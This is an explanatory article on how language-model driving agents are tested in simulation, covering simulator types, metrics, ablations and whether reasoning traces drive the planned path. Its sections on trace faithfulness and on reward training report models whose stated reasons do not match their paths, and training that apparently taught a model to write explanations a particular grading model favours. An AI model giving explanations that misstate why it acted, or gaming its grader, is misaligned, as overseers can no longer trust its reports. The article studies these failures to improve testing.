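# Testing language-model driving agents on rare events in simulation

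## Language-model driving agents, rare events and driving simulators

A language-model driving agent is a driving system in which a model pretrained on language, or on images and language, chooses or influences the vehicle's actions. Researchers began building these agents in 2023, largely hoping that knowledge from web text and images would help a vehicle handle situations that driving data barely covers. Most of the evidence for this idea comes from simulators, which are programs that model the road, the traffic and the vehicle.

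*Drive Like a Human* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a driver waiting at a junction while a pickup truck loaded with traffic cones crosses ahead. A person takes the cones for cargo, but software that has learned to treat cones as the edge of a roadworks zone may brake hard. Its developers can write a rule for cones on trucks or collect more pictures of them, but the same fix may fail when the cones have fallen off and really do close the lane. Fu and colleagues expect this patching to go on forever and propose common sense from a language model as the remedy. In their trial of the scene, they gave GPT-3.5, a text-only model, captions of two still photographs.

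Conventional driving systems have particular trouble with this truck. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues) describes these systems as a chain of separate modules for perception, localization, prediction, planning and control, in which errors in one module pass uncorrected to the next. Perception might detect every cone correctly and give the planner a list of their positions and speeds. But if the list has no field for recording that the cones are lying in a truck bed, the planner won't have the fact it needs most.

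### Rare, unfamiliar, dangerous

Engineers call such a scene a long-tail scenario, meaning a traffic situation that seldom occurs in driving data. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) uses the term for events that are both rare and safety-critical, while *Large Language Models for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Li, Katsumata and colleagues, 2024) uses it for those that are rare and complex. It is useful to distinguish rarity, unfamiliarity and danger because each can occur without the other two.

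An event can be rare, unfamiliar to a driving agent or dangerous without being the other two. Level crossings are rare, since most kilometres of road have none, but a developer can train on thousands of clips of them, and driving over one is safe when the barriers are up and no train is due. NVIDIA's engineers did something similar for the training set of the simulator described in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026). They searched the archive for scenes such as construction zones and odd weather, and gave those clips extra weight. If a city wrapped all its buses in life-size photographs of cyclists, the sight would be common and harmless by the next morning, but unfamiliar because no older recording contains it. A car braking hard in dense motorway traffic is dangerous, but it happens every day and driving data contain many examples.

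The cone truck is rare, perhaps unfamiliar, and harmless until the vehicle behind it brakes for nothing.

What we can conclude from a test result depends on these distinctions. We can estimate the expected number of failures on the road from a failure in a test only if we know the scenario's exposure, which is how often it occurs per kilometre or hour of real driving. Showing that an agent can handle unfamiliar situations requires knowing what it was trained on, and outsiders seldom know this for a model pretrained on web data. They may not know what driving data it was trained on either. According to *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of whether driving models react to hazards in their path, NVIDIA's model card for Alpamayo 1.5 mentions training on a range of public driving datasets, but no comparable information exists for Alpamayo 2.

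### Why developers simulate rare events

Suppose a scenario occurs once per million kilometres. Twenty test cars that each cover 200 kilometres a day will together meet it about once every 250 days, in whatever light and traffic there is at the time. A developer who releases new software every month will go through eight versions in that time, and the single observation applies only to the version that was running. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, add that road testing exposes other people to the failures the testers are looking for, and that statistically proving a human-like fatality rate would take hundreds of millions of kilometres. In a simulator, the developer can stage the scenario at will, vary it, repeat it for each new version, and run many copies in parallel without endangering anyone.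 The developer can then use the results as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Four designs

The simplest design gives a text model a written description of the scene. Fu and colleagues connected GPT-3.5 to HighwayEnv, a simple motorway simulator, through software tools that listed the available actions and checked each one against nearby vehicles. The model alternated between writing a thought, calling a tool and reading the result. In one run, its car was in the rightmost lane behind a slower vehicle. The tools reported that accelerating risked a collision, but that holding speed and moving left were both safe. GPT-3.5 moved left, citing greater flexibility. It passed more than 60% of its runs without training on the task. That is a respectable result for a text model, but the tools did the geometry and had already checked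 the safety of the options it chose from. Other early systems in Li and colleagues' survey used the language model to set brake and throttle values directly, or to select which conventional controller should run.

A second design uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, to guide a separate planner. In DriveVLM, the VLM writes out a manoeuvre and a few coarse waypoints, which a faster conventional planner turns into a detailed path. Senna's VLM states a decision in words, and a second network turns it into a path. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of these systems, warns that a wrong or ambiguous command from the VLM can pass directly into the plan. Two related designs do not meet the definition of an agent. In one, the VLM only narrates while a conventional controller drives. In the other, the VLM helps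 to train a compact planner, but no language model runs in the vehicle.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model further trained to output a planned path or control commands. Some VLAs write the path's coordinates as ordinary text. AutoVLA instead adds 2,048 special action tokens to the model's vocabulary and uses ten of them to represent five seconds of driving. It occasionally produces the wrong number of tokens, and therefore no valid path; *ReactBench-AD* dropped up to five samples per test condition for this reason. Alpamayo-R1 first generates a reasoning trace, which is text describing what the model sees and why it will act, and then passes its internal state to a separate decoder that produces the path.

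In the two-level design, a VLM writes instructions for a VLA. Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) built both levels of *SteerVLA* from the same small pretrained model, InternVL2-1B. They argue that a VLM retrained to output numbers tends to lose some of its pretrained knowledge, and that one that only writes instructions stays closer to its original task.

World-action models, which plan with a network pretrained to generate video, are a borderline case under this definition. Whether one counts as a language-model agent depends on how much of its pretraining involved text. The classification has begun to matter because NVIDIA reports that one such model collided less often than Alpamayo 1.5 in the same simulator.

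### From camera image to steering command

For example, when a construction site blocks SteerVLA's lane, its upper model receives the current front camera image, a few samples of the car's speed and heading from the last six seconds, and a route instruction such as "turn left in 50 m". It writes a reasoning trace that lists the relevant road users with their lane, direction and speed. Then it writes an instruction, which Gao and colleagues call a meta-action, such as "Accelerate cautiously with a slight left adjustment to avoid the construction site".

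The lower model receives the image and the instruction but not the trace, so any detail the upper model identified but left out of the instruction is lost unless the lower model also detects it in the image. The lower model outputs two sets of waypoints. The first sets the speed by giving the car's planned positions at quarter-second intervals, so points 2 metres apart mean 8 metres per second, or about 29 km/h. The second marks the path at 1-metre intervals and guides steering.

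Ordinary control engineering does the rest. A PID controller compares the wanted value with the actual one and computes a command from the error $e$, its accumulated sum and its rate of change:

$$u = K_p\,e + K_i\int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the waypoints imply 8, the speed error is −2 and the controller eases off or brakes. If the path runs through a point 5 metres ahead and half a metre to the left, the heading error is just under 6 degrees and the controller steers left. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, the whole sequence runs 20 times per simulated second.

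Alpamayo-R1 reaches a path by another route. Its decoder starts from random noise and refines it, in ten steps by default, into 64 pairs of acceleration $a$ and curvature $\kappa$, one pair for each tenth of a second. Speed $v$ and heading $\theta$ follow from

$$v_{i+1} = v_i + a_i\,\Delta T,\qquad \theta_{i+1} = \theta_i + \kappa_i v_i\,\Delta T + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa_i a_i\,\Delta T^2$$

and position follows from those. A car at 10 m/s with $a=-2$ and $\kappa=0.02$ (a bend of 50 metres' radius) is doing 9.8 m/s a tenth of a second later, has turned by about 1.1 degrees and has moved on by 99 centimetres. NVIDIA's team chose these quantities because training on raw positions made the model sensitive to sensor noise. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains, the decoder has access at every layer to what the VLM computed while it read the images and wrote the trace. The words can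 therefore influence the path. They need not match it, and the *Alpamayo-R1* team lists contradictions between trace and path among the faults that imitation training leaves behind.

### Closed-loop and open-loop tests

In a closed-loop test the agent's actions move the vehicle and so determine what it observes next. One cycle in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source research simulator, runs roughly like this:

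1. The renderer produces camera images from the vehicle's present position.
2. The agent takes the images and the vehicle's recent motion and returns a planned path.
3. A controller and a model of the vehicle's physics move the vehicle a short way along that path.
4. The other road users move, either as they did in a recording or as a traffic model dictates.
5. The renderer draws the scene from the new position, and the cycle starts again.

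In NVIDIA's protocol for Alpamayo 1.5, the agent makes a new plan ten times a second for 20 seconds, or 200 plans per run. That is long enough for small errors to add up and for the agent to correct them.

An open-loop test compares the agent's planned path with a recording, without letting the plan change what happens next. A common measure is the average distance between planned and recorded positions. The *Alpamayo-R1* team lets the model propose six paths and counts only the closest:

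$$\text{minADE}_6 = \min_{k=1,\dots,6}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert p_i^{(k)} - p_i^{\text{rec}}\rVert$$

On the team's set of difficult scenes, a half-billion-parameter model trained with reasoning traces had an error of 0.868 metres over six seconds, compared with 0.994 metres for the same model trained on paths alone. This measure is lenient because it counts only the best of six predicted paths, while a vehicle on the road has to commit to one without knowing which will turn out best.

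A larger problem is that the next image comes from the recording whatever the agent does. If an agent's every plan drifted 10 centimetres towards the kerb in the first tenth of a second, its average error in an open-loop test would stay small because each new image would still be from mid-lane. In a closed loop, it would leave the lane in about a second. An open-loop test can also give a bad score to a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling out around a parked van earlier than the human driver did. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which tests on fixed recordings and tests with feedback found different inputs that cause failures. Gao and colleagues accordingly treat their closed-loop results as primary and report only "comparable" performance on nuScenes, an open-loop benchmark of real drives.

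Closed-loop tests can also score the outcomes of an agent's driving. The usual measure in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, is the driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by penalty factors for infractions. An agent that completes 80% of its route with a penalty factor of 0.5 scores 40. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA scenarios, SteerVLA averaged 90.71, and the closest competing model, SimLingo, averaged 85.94.

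### What the simulator computes, replays and makes up

Simulators differ in how much of the scene comes from the real world, and the label "simulation" hides this completely.

| Simulator | Computed during the run | Taken from recordings | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighwayEnv | Motion of all vehicles | Nothing | Roads and traffic |
| CARLA | Vehicle physics, traffic, camera images | Normally nothing | Towns, road users, staged events |
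| nuPlan with log replay | Motion of the tested vehicle | Map, all other movements | Nothing |
| nuPlan with rule-based traffic | Motion of the tested vehicle and of surrounding cars | Map, starting positions | Other drivers' responses |
| Neural reconstruction | Motion of the tested vehicle, new camera views | Scene geometry and appearance, usually other movements | Edits, and surfaces no camera captured |
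| Generative world model (OmniDreams) | State of the tested vehicle | First image, map, usually other movements | Every later camera image |

HighwayEnv draws vehicles as rectangles on a flat road, with no photorealistic camera view. Its other drivers follow a standard formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration from its own speed $v$ and the gap $s$ to the car ahead:

$$\dot v = a\left(1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right),\qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

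Here $v_0$ is the driver's desired speed, $s^*$ the desired gap, $s_0$ a minimum gap, $T$ a time gap, $\Delta v$ the closing speed, and $a$ and $b$ comfortable rates of acceleration and braking. With $v=10$ m/s, $v_0=15$ m/s, $s_0=2$ m, $T=1.5$ s, $a=1$ m/s² and no closing speed, the desired gap is 17 m; at an actual gap of 10 m, the car brakes at about 2.1 m/s². Simulated road users that respond to the tested vehicle, as these do, are called reactive traffic. They respond to gaps and speeds, but the formula has no term for a hand signal or for cones in a truck bed.

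CARLA renders camera images from three-dimensional models of towns, vehicles and people, so it can test an agent that needs images. Designers create both the scenes and the rare events by hand, such as a pedestrian who steps out when the tested car comes within a set distance.

nuPlan starts from real drives. It gives the planner a map and the labelled positions of surrounding objects, which suits a text model better than a VLA that expects camera images. With log replay, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested vehicle does. If it stops where the human driver kept going, the recorded car behind will drive into it. The rule-based option replaces recorded cars with ones that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. They brake for the stopped vehicle, and they also lose whatever was odd about the original drivers.

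A neural reconstruction simulator renders new camera views from a three-dimensional model fitted to a recording of a real drive. The images can look like photographs near the original route, but *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes blurring, ghosting and floating geometry away from it. This is a problem for tests of rare events, because an agent that swerves around an obstacle leaves the recorded route when its cameras matter most.

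A generative world model is a learned video model that produces the next sensor images from a starting scene, the vehicle's motion and a prompt or layout. OmniDreams, trained on about 21,000 hours of driving, receives a first image, a text prompt for weather and light, and a schematic drawing of lanes and boxes that AlpaSim updates as the tested vehicle moves. The boxes set a pedestrian's position, and the video model generates the clothes, the gait and the street behind. NVIDIA's examples of what such models can depict include a mattress on top of a car, which is similar to the cone truck. The images arrive in batches, eight frames at a time for a single camera, and all movement within a batch is fixed in advance. At 30 frames per second, a batch lasts just over a quarter of a second, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 3.7 metres and the agent cannot respond to anything new.

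Each of these choices contributes to the reality gap, the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the corresponding real situation. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two problems it causes. If a simulator is easier than real driving, it creates false confidence by hiding failures that would occur in the real vehicle. Faults in the simulator itself create false alarms, and engineers then spend time on defects the vehicle does not have. Log replay can cause both problems. It can count a rear-end collision against the agent even though any attentive driver behind would have avoided it, and in the next scene it can leave out the reaction of a driver who would have responded to the agent's hesitation by pulling out to overtake.

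## Stating the claim and isolating what the language model contributes

Someone who says that a language model can cope with the truck full of traffic cones may be making any of five claims:

1. The model describes the scene correctly, including the fact that the cones are cargo.
2. It picks a sensible action, such as driving on at the same speed.
3. It drives past the truck in a closed-loop simulation.
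4. It does this more reliably than a matched system without the language model.
5. A vehicle that relies on it fails rarely enough in real traffic.

Each of these claims needs more evidence than the one before. Photographs with agreed answers can support a claim about how well the agent describes a scene. A claim that it chooses sensible actions also needs agreement on what is sensible, and drivers might well disagree about whether to slow down behind an untidy load. To show that the agent can drive through the scene, a tester needs a simulator and repeated runs, since an agent can choose the right action and carry it out badly. A comparison needs a second system with the same sensors, driving data and test scenes. For a claim about real traffic, the tester needs to know how often the scenario occurs and how often the agent fails in it, and needs some reason to trust the simulator that produced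 the failure rate.

The ladder ranks evidence and is not a theory of driving. A conventional system whose detector missed the cones would drive past the truck perfectly. We can therefore learn little about the role of language from a successful run until we compare it with a baseline.

### Two photographs and a narrow lane

Fu and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2023 paper that "the LLM exhibits the impressive ability to reason and solve long-tailed cases". GPT-3.5 passed more than 60% of their HighwayEnv runs, but those runs involved only ordinary traffic. They gave it the rare scenes separately, as text, and did not have it drive through any of them.

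LLaMA-Adapter v2, an image-captioning model, generated captions for the two cone-truck photographs. Fu and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 whether each scene was hazardous and what a car following the truck should do. When all the cones were in the truck bed, GPT-3.5 answered that the car didn't need to slow down and that slowing down might endanger other traffic. When cones were also scattered on the road, it recommended slowing down and keeping a distance.

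The test is well designed in that a small change in the scene calls for the opposite action, so a model that always answers "carry on" gets only one of the two scenes right. But the captions already supplied much of the reasoning. LLaMA-Adapter's caption for the first photograph included the common-sense inference being tested, that the truck might be taking the cones somewhere. There are also only two scenes, so a model choosing at random between the two actions would get both right a quarter of the time.

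In the narrow-lane case, two cars approach each other in a lane slightly wider than their combined width. GPT-3.5 recommended stopping to let the other car pass, which Fu and colleagues considered safe but too cautious. An expert told it to keep moving and nudge left. GPT-3.5 stored the correction and applied it in a similar case with different speeds and positions. This is evidence that the model can reuse advice, but the relevant test of its common sense in an unfamiliar scene is its first answer, which the expert had to overrule.

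The study supports a claim about choosing actions in two still scenes, given accurate captions, and a separate claim about driving in ordinary simulated traffic. It compared the language model with conventional drivers in HighwayEnv, mostly through examples of those drivers' odd behaviour, but it did not test any conventional system on the cones or the narrow lane. The phrase "solve long-tailed cases" suggests that an agent drove through rare events, which did not happen in the study.

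### How the claims changed

*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea of stored corrections into a working system, again in HighwayEnv. Before each decision, the language model receives a description of the traffic and a few similar past situations from a memory, along with the reasoning that suited them. After a crash, the model is told to review its decisions and find the mistake, and the corrected version goes into the memory. The memory began with five handwritten examples. Once it held 40, the median run lasted more than 25 of the 30 decision steps without a collision. Without any examples, the median was below five steps and no run succeeded.

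That last result is hard to reconcile with the earlier pass rate of over 60%, since both tests used the same simulator and gave the model no examples. One likely reason is that the model in the first study had safety-checking tools, whereas DiLu's had to work from a written description. Traffic density and the definition of a pass may also have differed. "Zero-shot" (without examples or training on the task) doesn't specify a test condition well enough, so a claim should also list the tools, rules and filters between the language model and the car's controls.

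DiLu performed about as well with 40 memories as reinforcement-learning agents did after 600,000 practice episodes. That is impressively little practice, but the comparison is uneven because DiLu began with a language model's pretraining and five worked examples, while the reinforcement-learning agents began from scratch.

By 2025, claims usually came with a baseline. *Alpamayo-R1* reported "up to a 12% improvement in planning accuracy on challenging cases" over a version that outputs only paths, as well as fewer departures from the road in simulation and a successful drive in a test vehicle. The abstract also calls the model a practical path towards Level 4, meaning a vehicle that needs no human fallback within set conditions. These claims differ considerably in strength. The 12% refers to the open-loop distance between a recorded path and the best of six predictions, so it doesn't measure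 how well the model drives.

In 2026, many papers claim a lead on a benchmark, as SteerVLA does over SimLingo on Bench2Drive. Both are vision-language-action models, so the result compares two ways of building a language-model agent and doesn't show whether either needs the language.

### What to remove in a matched comparison

A language model can help a driving agent in several ways, such as by bringing knowledge from pretraining. Training on reasoning traces may improve the agent, even if it never writes one while driving. Writing a trace as it drives may also improve its path. Comparing the agent with and without one of these components isolates only the contribution of the component removed.

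Suppose a tester trains three agents on the same driving data and runs them through the same rare scenarios. A network without language pretraining passes 50% of them. A language-pretrained network of the same size, trained only on paths, passes 62%. The same network trained on paths and reasoning traces passes 67%, or 66% when the tester stops it from writing the trace. Pretraining therefore adds 12 percentage points and training on traces adds 5, of which 1 comes from writing the trace while driving. The developer could truthfully advertise a reasoning agent that beats the baseline by 17 points, and most readers would attribute that gain to the visible reasoning.

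NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* makes part of this comparison. It fine-tunes the same half-billion-parameter model in three ways: on paths alone, on paths with short action labels such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and on paths with full reasoning traces. On the difficult scenes, the open-loop errors were 0.994, 0.928 and 0.868 metres. The labels accounted for 0.066 of the 0.126 metres gained, or just over half, and the reasoning traces added the rest. With a three-billion-parameter model on the ordinary test set, the errors were 0.976, 0.927 and 0.908 metres, so the labels accounted for a larger share. On that test set, the smaller model gained nothing from the labels unless it also had the route.

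Route information helped the small model more than reasoning traces did. On the ordinary test set, adding the route to the path-only version cut its error from 0.971 to 0.834 metres, and adding reasoning traces then cut it by another 0.040 metres. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes a similar imbalance in models trained on a question-and-answer corpus built from nuPlan. Removing the chain of thought changed planning scores only slightly, but removing information about navigation and the vehicle's own motion caused large drops. The paper suggests that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan.

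Neither experiment can fully answer the question. All three NVIDIA versions start from the same pretrained model, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of pretraining. Comparing models trained differently also doesn't show whether a finished model uses the text it writes. To find that out, the tester has to alter the images the model receives or the text it writes.

### Taking away the images

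A VLM may describe a scene fluently from the wording of the question alone. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions and answers about driving scenes. They put the questions to 12 VLMs with clear images, images corrupted in 15 ways, such as by snow, blur or lost frames, and entirely black images.

On multiple-choice questions about how a road user was moving, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with clear images and 59.5% with black ones. Guessing would give about 33%. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 60.0% with clear images but only 23.5% with black ones. Testing with clear images alone would have made the two models look nearly equal.

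GPT-4o could do this because the questions contain clues. They name the camera and the object's position in the frame, and a car at a given spot in the front camera usually moves in a predictable way. In the dataset from which DriveBench draws its questions, "going straight" is also the correct answer to 78.6% of questions about the tested vehicle's own behaviour, so Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers. On open-ended questions about prediction and planning, advice to keep a safe distance fits nearly every road. GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score on these questions without any image, with another language model grading the replies.

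This is especially bad for a claim about rare events, because a model that relies on patterns learned from typical traffic will do well on a test of typical traffic but fail when the typical answer is wrong.

Steady scores on corrupted images can mislead in the same way. When Xie and colleagues corrupted the images, human volunteers' scores on behaviour questions fell from 69.5 to 54.1, while GPT-4o's fell from 45.4 to 44.3. But GPT-4o scored 50.0 with no image, so its small drop isn't evidence of robustness. Naming the corruption in the question usually lowered the models' accuracy, partly because some began to reply that they couldn't tell. The benchmark counts that reply as an error, though it is often the right one for a driver.

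For DriveBench, Xie and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o could interpret from a single frame, which may inflate that model's score, and they tested only VLMs from 2024 or earlier. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five newer ones, including Alpamayo 1.5, on images with glare, fog, motion blur and blurred patches on the lens. The effect depended on the type of question. On French driving-theory questions, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 45.5% with clear images and between 44.3% and 45.5% with corrupted ones. On questions about counting and locating objects in real street scenes, blurred patches lowered its score from 50.0% to 43.6%, and glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score from 42.1% to 29.5%.

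These drops are mildly good news, because they mean the answers depended on the image. The flat theory-test scores are harder to interpret, because the model may have coped with the fog or may never have needed the picture. A run with black images would separate the two explanations, and adding one to any test of this kind takes almost no extra work. If the model scores no better with clear images than with black ones, the test can't support a claim that the model describes scenes correctly.

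Mammen and colleagues also measured confidence, and found that for Qwen3.5-9B the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 49.5 to 63.4 percentage points under glare. Adding these gaps to the accuracies above implies an average confidence of around 92% both with and without glare, so the model's confidence did not reflect the many additional errors it made under glare.

### Editing the reasoning

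Even an accurate trace may have little effect on the path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness means that the trace and the action agree, which an observer can check from ordinary outputs. Mechanistic faithfulness means that the action depends on the trace, and establishing this requires changing the trace and observing the effect on the action.

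Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four VLAs. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, fed it back and recorded the new path, with the camera images unchanged. Since any change of wording might disturb the path a little, they also fed in a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

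$$\Delta_T = D(a_T,\,a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{para}},\,a_{\text{self}})$$

Here $D$ is the average distance between two paths, $a_{\text{self}}$ the path that follows the model's own text, $a_T$ the path after the edit and $a_{\text{para}}$ the path after the paraphrase. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and the paraphrase by 0.3, the edit's effect is 0.6 metres. Manalu and colleagues also blanked the cameras, to have a large effect for comparison. These are the average shifts in metres for the three models they tested on a set of 349 real driving events:

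| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace deleted | 0.667 | 0.219 | 0.005 |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.475 |
| Decision rewritten as a different one | 0.261 | 0.483 | 0.639 |
| Decision negated | 0.037 | 0.101 | 0.600 |
| Cameras blanked (no paraphrase subtracted) | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

Removing AutoVLA's text affects it much more than changing what the text says. Alpamayo 1.5 is more sensitive to what its trace says. Deleting the trace moves the path no more than rewording it does, but putting a false decision in it moves the path by over half a metre on average and by about 2 metres at its far end. The model seems able to plan without the trace, but a wrong trace can still lead to a wrong path.

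Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak because even the strongest edit to Alpamayo 1.5 has only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a severe standard, since two metres can decide whether a car clears a parked truck. The measure also does not show whether the new path is better or worse.

It is also harder to decide which result we should want. Suppose a pedestrian is on the crossing and the tester replaces the agent's trace with one that says the road is clear. A good driving agent should stop anyway. Under the strict definition in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, a faithful agent would follow the altered trace, and the camera image could not restore the original action. The agent would hit the pedestrian, even though its explanations would be trustworthy. A developer who presents traces as the reason the vehicle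 behaves safely needs strong coupling between trace and action. If the developer instead relies on the cameras to catch a bad trace, the coupling must be weak, and the trace can't then be offered as a full account of what the vehicle did.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images instead of the text. They digitally removed an object that the model had given as its reason and ran the model again. The new traces consistently stopped mentioning the object, so the text did depend on the images, but the paths didn't always change. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it was nudging right because of a stopped truck on the left. After the truck was removed, it wrote that it was nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet it drove nearly the same path.

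The simplest check edits nothing and compares the stated direction with the side on which the path ends. On the same driving events, AutoVLA's path agreed with its text in 66 of 74 scenes, Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 and Alpamayo 1.5's in 71 of 155. The Alpamayo figures are about what chance would produce, but they may be somewhat unfair. A car that nudges right around an obstacle can be back in the middle of its lane before the path ends, and on a road that bends left it will finish to the left of its initial heading. A better check would measure sideways movement relative to the lane at the moment of the manoeuvre.

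In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) took a single scene and replaced the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 with texts that prescribed incompatible behaviours. The model's path stayed the same every time. But Manalu and colleagues found that false decisions did change this model's path across 349 events, so the single-scene result shows only that the text can have no effect on the path.

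### Rewarding the explanation

*Alpamayo-R1* used reinforcement learning to train the half-billion-parameter version of its model to explain itself better. In this method, the model produces several outputs for a scene, and training favours those with above-average rewards.

For the reasoning reward, a large reasoning model graded how well the model's trace matched a reference trace, from 0 to 5. The grader received both traces and the last camera images, but not the planned path. A second reward measured agreement between the model's trace and its path. Software translated the path into simple manoeuvres, extracted the intended behaviour from the trace, and gave 1 if speed and steering both matched and 0 otherwise. Traces that the software couldn't interpret also scored 0. A safety reward penalised dangerous or physically implausible paths.

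| Training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Agreement of trace and path | Close encounters | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% | 2.12 m |
| Plus reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% | 2.19 m |
| Plus reasoning and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% | 1.92 m |
| Plus reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% | 1.94 m |

Rewarding reasoning alone raised the critic's grade for the model's explanations by 45%, but the explanations matched the driving less often, and nearly half of the model's paths now failed the agreement check. The grade also overstates the improvement, because the same critic supplied the reward and graded the outcome, so training may have taught the model to write explanations that this particular critic scores highly.

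The consistency reward restored the agreement between the agent's text and its actions, but close encounters stayed at 6.2%. An agent can announce that it will pull out and then do so into a gap that is too small. Close encounters fell substantially, to 3.7%, only with the reward for safe paths, and both measures of the text then got slightly worse. A reader would not have detected this safety improvement from the text. NVIDIA's team gives no margins of error for these figures, so the smaller difference between 5.8% and 6.2% may be noise.

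A convincing trace is very weak evidence that the path is safe. Before using the trace "slowing for the pedestrian on the crossing" as safety evidence, a developer would have to establish that the pedestrian exists, which a comparison with a reference trace can check, and that the car slows down, which the agreement check covers. The developer would also have to show that the car slows because of the pedestrian, which requires removing the pedestrian and running the model again. Even then, the car may brake too late. Traces can still help engineers find faults, and a contradiction between trace and path is a good reason to look at a scene more closely.

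It is also uncertain whether the gain in agreement carries over to other checks. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 was not trained with reinforcement learning, but the later Alpamayo 1.5 was. Alpamayo 1.5 reacts more consistently to the content of its text but does no better on the left-or-right check.

### The case for pretraining

None of this refutes the original reason for using language models. Driving logs contain little of what people know about the world, and collecting more of them is a slow way to obtain that knowledge. Wen and colleagues give the example of a truck about to lose its load. A person who has never seen this happen still keeps back, because they know about ropes, weight and gravity from elsewhere. Web text and images contain a lot about falling objects, and a model pretrained on them might need few or no driving examples to respond sensibly.

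Some of the evidence fits the claim that language helps mainly where driving data are thin. In NVIDIA's comparison, reasoning traces cut the small model's error by 4.8% on the ordinary test set and by 12.7% on difficult scenes, with route information provided in both cases. The two cone-truck answers also fit, though two answers are weak evidence.

Chembu and colleagues tested more directly whether models understand what matters in a scene. Suppose a car approaches a green light with a pedestrian waiting by the crossing and a parked car on the shoulder. The light is the reason the car proceeds, the pedestrian would matter if they stepped into the road, and the parked car is irrelevant. Chembu and colleagues wrote 7,285 questions about such relationships, including what the car would have done if the light had been red. Random answers would score 45.8%. Cosmos-Reason-2 scored highest of the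 13 models, at 70.6%. They class it as a general-purpose VLM and credit its lead to extra training on physical-world tasks. Those tasks may have included driving, because *Alpamayo-R1* reports that the training data of the Cosmos-Reason model it used included driving videos. Qwen3-VL-8B, another general-purpose VLM, scored 66.0%.

Alpamayo 1.5, which builds on Cosmos-Reason-2, scored 36.9%. OpenREAD, another driving model, lost only 2.3 points against its own base model. These results give some quantitative support to Gao and colleagues' worry that driving training erodes pretrained knowledge, though the damage evidently varies a lot. Part of Alpamayo's loss may be superficial, because Chembu and colleagues marked unparseable answers wrong. Its below-chance score also suggests trouble with the answer format or a bias towards one answer, as well as missing knowledge.

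They also found almost no correlation between the quality of a model's answers and the error in its paths ($r=-0.1$), and concluded that language and planning are decoupled. But with 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.62 to 0.48. The data therefore can't exclude a correlation of −0.62, which would mean that models with better answers also plan considerably better paths.

General-purpose models have relevant knowledge, but we don't yet know how much of it remains after driving training and affects the planned path. A direct test would remove every clip of one kind of scene, such as vehicles carrying road signs or cones, from a driving dataset. It would then train two networks of the same size on the remaining data, only one of them with language pretraining, and have both drive through that kind of scene in closed loop. The web images used in pretraining may well include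 cones on trucks, which is acceptable because the claim is that such material helps. But including the test scenes or their answers in the pretraining data would spoil the test, so the tester needs new scenes, in enough variations that neither network can pass by luck.

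## Constructing rare scenarios

A tester who wants new scenes of vehicles carrying cones can look for them in driving logs, rebuild them from crash reports or script them by hand. Software can also search for scenes in which the agent fails, and generative models can simulate the other road users or generate the whole scene. All of these methods distort the scenes somewhat, so the tester has to work out whether a failure came from the agent or from the scene.

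### Searching driving logs

Driving logs record real roads, traffic and behaviour, and how often each scene occurred, but they contain few rare events. NVIDIA trained OmniDreams on about 21,000 hours of driving, which is 630,000 kilometres if the average speed was 30 km/h. An archive of that size has a slightly better than even chance of containing no example of a scene that occurs once per million kilometres.

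One way to speed up the search is to run an existing planner through the archive and keep the scenes it handles badly. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, tried this with PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that scores 92% on ordinary nuPlan scenes. They found 51 scenes in which it scored below 60% and looked into the causes:

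| Cause of the low score | Scenes |
|---|---|
| The tested vehicle started off the road or too close to an obstacle | 13 |
| An object suddenly appeared in its path | 7 |
| Simulated drivers behaved recklessly, for example by running a red light | 8 |
| The planner made a basic mistake, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |
| The vehicle hit a pedestrian who was repeating recorded movements | 6 |
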